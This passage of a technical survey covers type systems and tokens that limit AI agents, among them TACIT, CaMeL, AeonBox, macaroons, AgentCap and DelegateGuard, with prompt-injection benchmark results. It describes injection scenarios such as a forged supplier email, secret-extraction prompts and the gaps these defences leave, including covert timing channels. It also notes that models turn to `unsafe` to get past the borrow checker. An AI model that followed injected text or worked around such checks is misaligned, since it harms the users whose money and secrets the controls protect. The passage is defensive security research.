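The text that a model reads and writes has no type. If an agent's context contains the words "permit 2", the model can repeat them in ten tool calls or pass them to both helpers. The compiler can't prevent this because it checks the harness before the model writes anything.

The harness can convert the text into a typed permit at the point where it arrives:

```rust
match permits.remove(&id) {
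    Some(permit) => pay(permit),
    None         => refuse(),
}
```

The first request for permit 2 takes it out of the table and uses it up. The harness refuses the second request because the permit is no longer there. The table catches the model's repeated requests while the agent is running, whereas Rust's types catch mistakes by the harness's programmer, who can't call `pay` without a permit or call it twice with the same one.

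Rust also helps when two helpers ask for permit 2 at the same moment. Removing an entry requires a mutable borrow of the table, and only one can exist at a time. If the harness handles requests in parallel, the compiler requires a lock or some other way to make removals happen one at a time. The mint needed similar care with simultaneous deposits.

Types can't tell whether the model chose the right permit, so Borough's false email would still work.

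### Revoking a permit that someone else owns

Sole ownership makes revocation harder. When the harness gives a permit to a helper, the helper becomes its only owner and the harness loses access to it. If the invoice then turns out to be fake, the harness can't cancel the permit. *How Capabilities Work in Austral* lists among the language's limitations that a capability's owner can give it up, but nobody else can take it away.

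Lending the permit doesn't solve the problem, because the lender can't end the loan early and regains full control only when the borrower has finished with the permit.

The workaround that *How Capabilities Work in Austral* suggests is to have each capability contain an identifier, and to check that identifier against a table every time someone uses the capability. The issuer controls the table and can remove an entry whenever it likes. In Rust, the payment function might become:

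```rust
pub fn pay(permit: Permit, valid: &mut Table) -> Result<Receipt, Revoked>
```

The helper still can't copy its permit, and the harness can cancel it at any time before the payment goes out. But owning a permit no longer guarantees that it will work, so every program has to handle a refusal. Austral's programmers would also have to write this check separately for each type of capability.

If the harness deletes the entry when it makes a payment, the table alone would prevent double spending, as the mint does. The affine type would still let the compiler find a double payment in the harness's code, or in a program the agent writes, before any money moves. It would also keep each permit with one holder, so a helper couldn't lose its payment because someone else used a copy first.

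## Type-checking the agent's own code before it runs

If the accounts agent submits a whole program instead of the untyped text of a tool call, a compiler can type-check the program and reject it before it reaches the mailbox or the bank. Rust's ownership rules would catch a permit used twice, but they wouldn't stop the program from opening the director's mail. Odersky and colleagues built TACIT around Scala 3 instead, because Scala's types can record which capabilities a piece of code can reach.

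### From a program to its result

TACIT runs as an MCP server, so an existing agent can connect to it without modification. The agent passes a short program to a tool named `execute_scala`. The Scala compiler checks the program under a set of restrictions called safe mode. If it finds an error, none of the program runs, and the agent receives the error message and can try again. If the program passes, TACIT runs it and returns the output.

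The program can reach files, other programs and the network only through a small library of capabilities. This library and the other reusable parts come to about 1,000 lines of Scala. An agent can also keep a session open, and the compiler then checks each new program against the variables from earlier ones.

Odersky and colleagues assume that an attacker may fully control the model. They trust the compiler, the library, the software that runs the program and, optionally, a second model on the user's machine. TACIT must also be the agent's only way to act. In one of their tests, they removed the agent's built-in tools for reading files and running shell commands, since an agent with a shell could bypass the compiler.

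### Capture sets

Capture checking is an experimental Scala feature that adds a list of capabilities to a value's type. This list, called a capture set, contains every capability the value may be able to reach. For example, `Logger^{out}` is the type of a logger that can reach the file `out`. Function types work the same way:

| Type | What the function may use |
|---|---|
| `Invoice -> Int` | No capabilities |
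| `Invoice ->{log} Int` | Only `log` |
| `Invoice => Int` | Any capability |

A function of the first type is called pure. The compiler works out most capture sets by itself, so programmers write them mainly where they want to set a limit. Suppose `addUp` accepts only pure functions:

```scala
def addUp(invoices: List[Invoice], f: Invoice -> Int): Int = ...

addUp(invoices, inv => inv.amount)    // accepted: uses no capability

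addUp(invoices, inv => {
  log.write(inv.text)                 // rejected: uses log
  inv.amount
})
```

The function in the second call has the type `Invoice ->{log} Int`. A value can be used only where the expected type allows every capability in the value's capture set. Here the expected type allows none, so the compiler reports that `log` "cannot flow into capture set {}". A pure function always passes this check because its capture set is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set.

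Capture sets also track references through wrappers. A `payAcme` object built around the bank connection would have a type such as `Payer^{bank}`, so a reviewer can see without reading its code that it reaches the bank. The type doesn't show that it can pay only Acme, so the reviewer still has to read the wrapper to confirm that.

This tracking removes some of the inconvenience of object capabilities. Languages such as E ban global capabilities. Scala can allow them, because a function that uses one has it in its type and can't be treated as pure. Scala can also pass capabilities to functions implicitly, which saves programmers from adding a parameter at every level. The extra checking is fairly fast, taking less than 15% of total compilation time on Scala's own standard library, according to *What's in the Box* (2025).

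### A file system that can't leave its block

In TACIT, a program asks for access to one folder and receives a file-system capability that it can use only inside a block of code:

```scala
val text = requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
  access("/invoices/4411.txt").read()         // accepted: returns plain text
}

val reader = requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
  () => access("/invoices/4412.txt").read()   // rejected: still needs the folder
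}
```

The second block tries to return a function that would read a file later. That function captures the file system, so its type has to mention the file system. But the type of a block's result has to make sense outside the block, where this particular file system has no name. No suitable type exists, so the compiler rejects the program. The same rule stops the program from returning the capability inside a list or storing it in a variable outside the block. In one test program, an agent tried to return a list of file handles, each of which captured the file system, and got a compiler error.

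This ends a capability at a definite point without the forwarders and membranes that E needs for revocation. But the harness can't use it to cut off access halfway through a block, and text the program has already read remains available.

The library checks which folder the program uses at runtime; the compiler doesn't check this. If code inside the block above tries to access `/payroll/june.txt`, the library blocks it. Similar blocks grant access to named commands or internet hosts.

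### Data the model can use but not see

Even a program with narrow permissions could read a secret and print it, which would put the secret in the model's context. TACIT can therefore return the contents of sensitive files in a container called `Classified`. A program can't take the contents out. It can only pass a function to the container's `map` method, which applies the function and wraps the result in a new container:

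```scala
val key = readClassified("/secrets/bank-key.txt")

key.map(k => k.trim)                // accepted: the result stays wrapped
key.map(k => { println(k); k })     // rejected: printing needs a capability
```

The function must be pure, so it can't print the key, save it to an ordinary file or send it over the network. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity, meaning that only the part of the program that handles the secret must be free of side effects. If the program prints the container itself, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real contents through a separate channel.

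The trusted second model can work with the contents. For example, the program can ask it to summarize a classified document, and the summary comes back classified. Wrapping also protects against prompt injection, because a model that never sees a document can't follow instructions hidden in it. If the harness wrapped every invoice, Borough's false email would not reach the model that plans the accounts agent's work, though it might still mislead the second model. The agent would then need a trusted function for paying wrapped invoices, since a pure function can't make a payment.

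These protections would fail if a program could hide a capability from the compiler. Ordinary Scala offers several ways to do that, including reflection and type casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. Safe mode forbids them and restricts programs to safe libraries. An error message might also contain a secret. Safe mode can't forbid errors, because even dividing by zero raises one, so TACIT catches them as the program runs and turns them into ordinary values, which can stay wrapped.

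### Testing for leaks

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and a database. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected attacks, some of which contained Scala code ready to read the secret files. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets, either directly or while posing as someone with authority. Each of two models went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with the secrets as plain text:

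| | Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 120 trials with injected attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks in 11 trials where the user asked for secrets | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Trials with no leak | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The injected attacks don't show a clear difference between the two modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them even without the types, and a difference of three leaks in 120 trials for MiniMax could be chance. The difference was clearest when the user asked for the secrets. MiniMax revealed them in 8 of 11 trials with plain text and in none with wrapping.

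Even with no leaks in 131 independent trials, the true leak rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The type rules are stronger evidence because they apply to any program the model submits. The test also checked only for secrets in the agent's output, so it would have missed other damage, such as a deleted file.

Wrapping didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks that either model completed. Sonnet did much worse with plain text, possibly because it ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

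### Whether the checks get in the way

To find out whether typed programs make agents less useful, Odersky and colleagues ran τ²-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer-service conversations. The figures are averages over ten runs of each task:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
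| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

All three models did slightly better with TACIT, but on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 125 with TACIT and 130 with ordinary tools. On τ²-bench, the compiler rejected between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs, depending on the model and the task, and those usually needed only one or two more attempts. Typical mistakes, such as forgetting that a dollar sign has a special meaning in Scala text, had nothing to do with security.

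The customer-service tools returned ordinary data, with nothing wrapped in `Classified`. The results therefore show that models can write typed Scala, but not how well they work when they can't see the data.

A later system from the same group, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), got less encouraging results. It lets a program contain gaps, each with a task in plain English and the type of result it needs. When the program reaches a gap, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding program. The new code can contain further gaps, so an agent can divide its work into smaller pieces as it goes.

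DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The paper's abstract describes the two as "on par", which is generous. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code for retail tasks. With a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected only 3.2% of the retail code but 89% of the code for telecom tasks. But Flash-Lite did almost as badly on telecom with ordinary tool calls, solving 15.8% of the tasks compared with 14.9% with LACUNA.

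Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have seen less Scala than Python in training. Whatever the cause, rejected code can't do damage, but the agent makes no progress until it writes code that compiles.

### CaMeL and the AgentDojo results

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) protects data while a program is running. One model, the planner, writes the program from the user's request without access to outside data, and a second model extracts information from that data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can stop values from untrusted sources reaching places they shouldn't.

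CaMeL tracks the data, while TACIT tracks what the code can do. Odersky and colleagues list several advantages of their own approach, TACIT. Its programs can use most of Scala, while CaMeL's planner must write in a small subset of Python and can't define functions. CaMeL loses track of a value once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, but TACIT's wrapped data never enters the conversation. TACIT also rejects a bad program before it starts, whereas CaMeL may stop one after some of its actions have taken effect.

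Both systems ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, messages and other content an agent reads. This table gives the share of tasks that each system completed, using CaMeL's published results:

| Model | Area | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| | Workspace | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| | Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
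| | Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| | Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| | Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| | Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |

With o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate was 28.5 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on workspace tasks, such as handling email and calendars, and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' results as comparable, which isn't true of these tasks. With Gemini, the results were much closer, except on travel tasks, where CaMeL almost completely failed.

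The reason for the gaps isn't clear. TACIT wrapped nearly everything the agent could read in these two areas, including the list of Slack channels, which probably made planning harder. But CaMeL's planner can't read the data either.

Only one attack in about 1,900 trials succeeded against each of CaMeL and TACIT, and eight succeeded against LACUNA. TACIT's one failure was arguably a false alarm. An attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in some reviews, and the agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

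LACUNA's failures show that a type checker enforces only the permissions a developer has chosen. Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker can still persuade a model to misuse a capability that its task needs. The version of TACIT used for AgentDojo may also have been less strict than the one tested for leaks. Its instructions to the model mention side effects inside functions passed to `map`, so those functions may have been able to take some actions.

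### What a sandbox can't see

Suppose the accounts agent runs in a sandbox that lets it read the mailbox and contact the company that hosts its model. If the agent reads a private email and sends the text to that company, the sandbox won't stop it, because both operations are permitted and the leak comes from passing data from one to the other.

TACIT can catch this if the email is wrapped, because the compiler checks what the program does with each value. A sandbox still helps if the program escapes through a bug in the Java software that runs Scala, which the type checker can't prevent. Odersky and colleagues recommend using both for security-critical systems.

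### AeonBox and a session that remembers

A capture set shows what a program can reach but not what it has already done. An agent might reasonably be allowed to post publicly until it reads something private. Fonseca's *AeonBox* proposes a way to express that condition in types.

AeonBox uses refinement types, which add a logical condition to an ordinary type. For example, a division function can require its second argument to be a nonzero integer. The compiler rejects a call unless it can prove that the argument isn't zero. Fonseca uses liquid types, a kind of refinement type for which an automatic solver finds the proofs.

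His example is an agent that works with public and private code repositories. Each action needs a session, and the session's type records whether the agent has read anything private. In simplified notation:

```
read : (s : Session, r : Repo)
       → new session, tainted if r is private or s was tainted

post : (s : Session that is not tainted, r : Repo that is public, text)
       → Issue
```

Suppose a bug report contains a hidden instruction to publish the largest private repository. The agent follows it and writes a program that reads the repository and posts its contents. Reading the repository returns a tainted session, and posting requires an untainted one, so the program doesn't compile.

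The session also has to be linear. Otherwise, the program could keep the old, untainted session, read the private repository and then use the old session to post. With a linear type, reading uses up the old session and leaves only the tainted one, so the program can't present an out-of-date record of what it has done.

Fonseca's code also includes a function that creates a clean session. He says only the harness creates sessions. This restriction is essential because a program that could call the function could erase its history. The capability to create sessions needs the same protection as the root capability in Austral.

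The rule is fairly broad, since an agent that has read one private file can't post anything in public, even something unrelated. An accounts agent under a similar rule might be unable to write to any supplier after reading a private email. Fonseca describes a design and a worked example but reports no measurements, so it isn't known how often such a rule would block useful work.

### Can models satisfy a stricter compiler?

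There is more evidence about Rust, because models write much more of it. Recent studies have counted how often model-written Rust fails to compile for any reason, but they don't give a separate pass rate for the borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces Rust's ownership and borrowing rules.

Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, tested seven models on two kinds of Rust task: translating programs from C, and using libraries that had recently changed. They compared code written without help, code that the model could correct after seeing compiler errors, and code that the compiler also checked while the model was still writing it:

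| | No feedback | Feedback afterwards | Feedback during writing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models and tasks | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, changed libraries | 51.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The figures are the share of outputs that didn't compile. They overstate the difficulty of ordinary Rust because the researchers chose hard tasks. For translation, they left out about 80 of 100 tasks because leading models could already solve them without feedback. The improvement from feedback is more relevant to agents, since a harness can return compiler errors to the model, as TACIT does. Retrying takes time, however, and the models had up to 15 or 20 attempts.

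Ownership doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty in these tasks. The most common error that Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues caught during writing was a value of the wrong type, which accounted for more than a third of reports. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied failed programs in Rust and three other languages and found that every model often made basic mistakes, such as undeclared variables, missing imports and simple type mismatches, though they used programming-contest problems and mostly small or older models. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) attributes most errors to ownership and borrowing, but the count by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues doesn't support that as a general rule.

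A program can compile and still bypass the rules the type checker is meant to enforce. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that models often turn to `unsafe` blocks when the borrow checker rejects their code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues told their models not to use `unsafe`, but allowed them to make types cloneable in translation tasks, which would let a program copy a payment permit. None of these studies tested whether models can do useful work with values they must not copy.

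### What the type checker leaves open

TACIT doesn't prevent covert channels, the kind of leak that Lampson described in 1973. A pure function can't send a secret anywhere, but it can take longer to run if the secret starts with a particular letter. Anyone who can time the program learns one bit, and could repeat the process to learn more.

The compiler also can't check programs written in other languages. If a Scala program may run `git` or a shell script, the protection depends on what that command can do, so Odersky and colleagues advise allowing only specific, safe commands and adding a sandbox.

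Users also have to trust the second model. TACIT's library presents a request to this model as a pure operation, but the compiler can't tell whether the model's software saves what it receives. If the software saves a document and reveals it in answer to a later question, the types won't show the leak. A malicious document can also distort the model's summary, even though the model has no tools.

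Some library code needs features that safe mode forbids. A cache, for instance, has to change a stored table even though the function that uses it appears pure. A programmer can mark such code as safe, and the compiler then accepts it without checking. This resembles `unsafe` in Rust, and a mistake in the marked code could make every program that uses it unsafe.

Machine-checked proofs show that the basic type system behind capture checking is safe. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) gives such a proof for a version that can also sort capabilities into kinds. But these proofs cover small models of the language, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs a proof that it has the properties they want.

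For the accounts agent, the most important omission is that capture checking doesn't count. It controls which capabilities a program can reach and how long they last, but not how often the program uses them:

```scala
payAcme.pay(120)                               // may reach the bank

for i <- 1 to 100 do payAcme.pay(120)          // may reach the bank
```

The capture set is the same for both lines, and the compiler accepts both, although the second spends $12,000. Scala can mark a capability as exclusive, which stops two parts of a program from using it at the same time but still lets one part use it repeatedly. To enforce the $500 limit, `payAcme` would have to keep a running total, or the program would need a type whose values it can use up.

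## Credentials that leave the program: signed tokens, delegation and single use

Even if Scala had a payment permit that a program could use up, the compiler could guarantee the $500 limit only inside the program it checked. The bank runs on other machines, and the accounts agent's helpers may too. To reach them, the harness has to send the right to pay over a network as bytes, which the compiler's guarantee doesn't cover.

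Designers have three main ways to make up for this. A broker can keep the real secret and give the agent only a handle. The issuer can tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. The service that accepts the token can count its uses.

### Keeping the secret in a broker

A broker is a trusted program that holds a credential and makes calls for programs that don't have it. Anthropic's vault and proxy work this way, with a token for the agent's session as the handle. Anthropic could have given the sandbox narrower tokens instead, but that would have meant assuming there were things Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and this assumption could fail as Claude improves.

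In Docker's sandboxes, the agent gets only a placeholder credential, such as `proxy-managed`. A proxy outside the sandbox writes the real credential into each request to an approved service.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a broker that also limits what the agent does. In GitHub's ordinary automation service, every process on the machine can read the secrets, which is the same weakness as in Anthropic's early design. For agents, GitHub moved these secrets into separate trusted containers, one for MCP server credentials and another for the model provider's key.

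An agent without secrets can still flood a project with pointless requests. GitHub therefore holds its changes in a buffer until the agent finishes. Ordinary software then discards the kinds of changes that the workflow's author didn't allow, applies limits such as three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.

A handle can also be a string, which anyone who sees it can copy. The handle is safer than the bank's own key because it works only at the broker, which can stop accepting it when the session ends. But the broker becomes part of the trusted base, and an attacker who takes it over gets every credential it holds. Every call must also go through the broker, which is awkward if a helper runs at another company.

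### Tying a token to a key

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another service. Its access tokens are usually bearer tokens. In *RFC 9449*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues define an extension called DPoP that ties each token to a key pair. The harness creates the pair and keeps the private key. When it requests a token, it proves that it has the private key, and the authorization server, which issues the tokens, links the new token to the matching public key.

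The harness then has to attach a new signed proof to every request. For a payment, the proof would contain roughly this:

```
method    POST
address   https://bank.example/payments
time      10:42:07
id        7f3a91...                 // new for every request
token     hash of the access token
```

The bank checks the signature against the public key linked to the token. It also checks that the method and address match the request and that the proof is recent. An attacker who finds the token in a log can't produce a valid signature.

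Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code next to the key can request signatures, even when hardware prevents anyone from copying the key. Code with access to the key can also prepare proofs with future dates. In their example, a bank employee makes a batch of proofs at work and uses them later on another computer, avoiding the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that it recently issued.

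The proof doesn't cover the request body, which would normally contain the payment amount. Encryption protects the body on its way to the bank, but a program can still change it before it leaves. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design for controlling companies' agents, has the harness finalize the complete request, check it and send it unchanged. The harness also holds the private key, which the model never receives.

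DPoP also doesn't limit how often the holder uses a token. A server can refuse a proof whose identifier it has seen before, but the harness can sign a hundred new proofs for the same token and make a hundred payments.

A helper on another machine can't use the harness's token unless it also gets the key or asks the harness to sign for it. The usual alternative is to give the helper its own token. OAuth has a procedure for exchanging a token for a narrower one, but *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, notes that only the authorization server can issue the narrower token. *CAPMAS* (2026), which describes a system for delegating access among agents, says this exchange requires a network request each time one agent passes authority to another.

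### Adding restrictions without asking the issuer

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The token uses HMAC, which combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

Suppose every payment has to pass through a gateway, a trusted program that can refuse it. The gateway has a secret key K and gives the agent a macaroon for payments of up to $500 each. The agent wants a helper to pay only Acme, and no more than $120 at a time, so it adds two restrictions, called caveats:

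```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 500")             // the agent's macaroon ends here
s2 = HMAC(s1, "supplier = Acme Paper")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 120")             // the helper's macaroon ends here
```

Each code serves as the key for the next. The helper receives the four lines of text and the last code, s3. When the helper asks for a payment, the gateway starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s3. If the helper deletes the last caveat, the gateway's calculation ends at s2, which doesn't match. The helper can't work out s2 from s3, so it can't repair the macaroon. It can add "amount <= 400", but this doesn't loosen the existing caveats because a request must satisfy all of them.

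A caveat can also require evidence from another service, such as confirmation from the company's approval system. Whoever adds this caveat chooses a new key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one that the approval system can decrypt and one that the gateway can decrypt. If the approval system grants approval, it uses the key to create a second macaroon, which the helper sends with its request. The gateway can check this second macaroon without contacting the approval system. The second macaroon can expire within seconds. The helper also ties it to the first before sending it, so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse it elsewhere.

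Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires K and anyone with K could create or alter macaroons. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, a Biscuit consists of signed blocks, and each signature covers the block's content and the public key for the next block. The holder can therefore add a block of its own, and any service with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain. Blocks contain rules in a small logic language:

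```
check if operation("pay"), supplier("Acme Paper"), amount($a), $a <= 120;
```

Later blocks can add conditions but can't grant new rights. The tokens are small. In the documentation's example, a token with four file permissions takes 249 bytes, and limiting it to reading one file increases its size to 385 bytes.

Developers of agent systems have adopted the idea. In *CAPMAS*, an agent that coordinates others narrows its macaroon to one department's data before passing it on. Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal for delegation tokens also builds on macaroons, according to *AIP*. *AIP* also argues that macaroon caveats are too simple to express time limits or limits on a tool's arguments. That seems wrong, since Birgisson and colleagues used both kinds of limit in their examples.

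Macaroons and Biscuits bring a token closer to least privilege, but anyone can still copy them. A caveat can reduce the damage by restricting the token to requests from a particular network address or from a caller that proves it has a particular key.

### One payment token and two helpers

Suppose the gateway issues token 82, which permits a single payment of $120 to Acme. The agent gives it to helper A. Later the agent, misled by an email, gives a copy to helper B. Helper A adds a caveat requiring payment before 11:00, and then both helpers try to pay.

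| Request | Signature valid | Restrictions met | Token 82 already used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays Acme $120 | Yes | Yes | No | The gateway records token 82 as used and pays |
| B pays Acme $120 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The gateway refuses |

The service can't use cryptography to tell the two requests apart, because both tokens are genuine. Adding the words "use once" to the token wouldn't help either, since using a token doesn't change the copies. Biscuit's documentation includes a rule that requires a user's credit to be above zero, but the service that checks the token has to supply the current figure. A single-use rule also depends on outside information.

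The gateway's code could be short:

```
function pay(token, request):
    fail unless token is genuine and request meets its restrictions
    fail unless used.addIfAbsent(token.id)    // one indivisible step
    bank.pay(request.supplier, request.amount)
```

The second check must use the identifier at the start of the chain. Helper A's extra caveat gave its token a different final code, so a gateway that compared whole tokens would treat the two copies as unrelated. The lookup and the update must also happen as one step, as with the mint's deposits.

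If the gateway runs on two machines with separate lists, each will accept the token once. They need a shared record. Fett and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with DPoP, where rejecting repeated proofs may be impractical if several servers behind one address share no state. KeyKOS had an easier job with its single-use resume keys because its kernel could find every copy and empty it. A gateway can't reach the copies, so it can only refuse them. (If the bank's reply gets lost, the gateway also has to decide whether the token is really spent.)

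Narrowing a token doesn't solve this problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that two helpers can hold equally narrow tokens when only one use remains, and nothing in the tokens determines which helper owns that use. Spending limits have the same problem. The tokens in *AIP* carry a dollar limit that can only shrink as agents pass them on, but the limit applies to each token separately, so other software has to add up the spending.

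### How AgentCap issues a token

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines signed tokens with a gateway that tracks their use. The agent reaches its MCP tools only through a wrapper. For each call, the model declares an intent from a fixed list, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a token. The gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

A token has 13 fields. The example values here are for the accounts agent:

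| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | 82 |
| Agent | accounts-agent |
| Action | write |
| Resource | bank transfers |
| Declared intent | pay a bill |
| Session | Monday morning's run |
| Agent's trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 10:42:00 |
| Expiry | 10:42:30 |
| Budget | 1 call |
| Prerequisites | permission to check the balance |
| Groups for forbidden combinations | financial writes |
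| Audit record | entry 5120 |

The budget counts calls rather than dollars, so it doesn't enforce the $500 limit. The signature protects the 13 fields, but it can't show how many calls remain or whether someone has revoked the token. The gateway gets this information from its own records. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match the token.

The policy engine issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

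- The system hasn't isolated the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour.
- The capability is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, come from acceptable sources.
- The policy allows the declared intent for this capability.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds valid tokens for all the prerequisites in the same session.
- The new token wouldn't give the agent a forbidden combination of capabilities.

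The condition on intent is weak because the model supplies the intent, and a hijacked model can supply a false one, such as paying a bill. The condition still stops the agent from using a capability for a purpose that the policy doesn't list.

The trust score starts at 0.8. Each normal outcome raises it slightly, and each refused request or other anomaly cuts it by 30%:

normal: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)  
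anomaly: t′ = 0.7t

Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274, and the system then isolates the agent. Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. With their default settings, one refused request would therefore block new payments until the agent had 79 normal outcomes. An attacker who can't steal money could still stop the company from paying its suppliers by provoking a single refusal.

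### Passing an AgentCap token to a helper

An agent can give a helper a token derived from its own. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further times that agents may pass the authority on. The helper's token, marked with a prime, must satisfy:

a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

Since d falls at every step, the chain can't go on forever. The gateway checks every signature and every narrowing step back to the token the policy engine issued, and refuses the call if anyone has revoked a token in the chain. Agents in a different session can't use the token.

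The rule is stricter than necessary in one way, because a helper's token must name the same resource as its parent. An agent with a token for bank transfers can't limit a helper to Acme, though it could with a macaroon. The rule is also too loose for payments, because it compares each helper's token with the parent token but not with the other helpers' tokens. An agent with a budget of one call could give both helpers a budget of one call, and each could then make a payment. To stop the second payment, the gateway would have to count both calls against the parent's budget.

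### Where an argument came from

A token for bank transfers is little protection if an attacker can choose the recipient. AgentCap therefore lets the policy's author mark an argument as protected and label each source of data as trusted, such as the user's instructions, or untrusted, such as the free text of a retrieved document. The policy engine does not issue a token if the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the number also appears in a trusted source.

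This would stop a payment to a new bank account supplied in an email. It might not stop a payment based on Borough's false claim to handle Acme's billing. Borough is an approved supplier, so if the policy treats the supplier list as trusted, Borough's account passes, because AgentCap checks that a trusted source mentions the recipient, not that the company owes the recipient money.

### AgentCap's test results

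Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on the 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo and the 1,054 in InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions. They used GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4's reasoning turned off:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed when there was no attack |
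|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

They ran each condition once, so small differences such as GPT-4o's gain on AgentDojo may be due to chance, but the fall in successful attacks is much too large for chance to explain.

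AgentCap doesn't block every attack in these benchmarks, despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. About 5% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded on AgentDojo under the same policy, so the policy leaves openings that GPT-5.4 happened not to use. Suresh and Gao sort the remaining attacks into three groups. Some only needed the model to write a particular answer, without using a tool, some changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, and some supplied a protected argument through an unlabelled field.

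Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model writes the policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without attacks and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. More attacks also succeeded against Progent. These results reflect more than the method of enforcement, because Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies themselves after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks. They fixed the policies before the test and included no rules about particular attacks. A company that had to write policies for less predictable work might get worse results.

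Smaller tests covered individual protections. In one, a version of the system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let through eight calls before its budget ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work. AgentCap also rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or reuse it in another session. These tests confirm that the software follows its rules, but they are weaker evidence than the benchmarks of how it handles attacks that nobody planned for.

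### DelegateGuard: purposes and cascading revocation

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after an agent delegates part of its work. The system keeps every capability in a table inside a trusted monitor, and agents refer to entries by identifier. Each entry records the capability's holder and purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations, the number of further delegations allowed, and whether the capability has been revoked.

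A purpose is a path, such as `contract.summarize`. A helper that only formats the summary could receive `contract.summarize/format`. The helper's data, operations and destinations must all be subsets of its parent's. A DelegateGuard agent can therefore give a helper fewer destinations, whereas AgentCap keeps the resource fixed. The purpose adds little protection against a hijacked helper, because the helper states the purpose of each action. In tests where an attacker chose misleading purposes, the blocking came from the limits on data and destinations.

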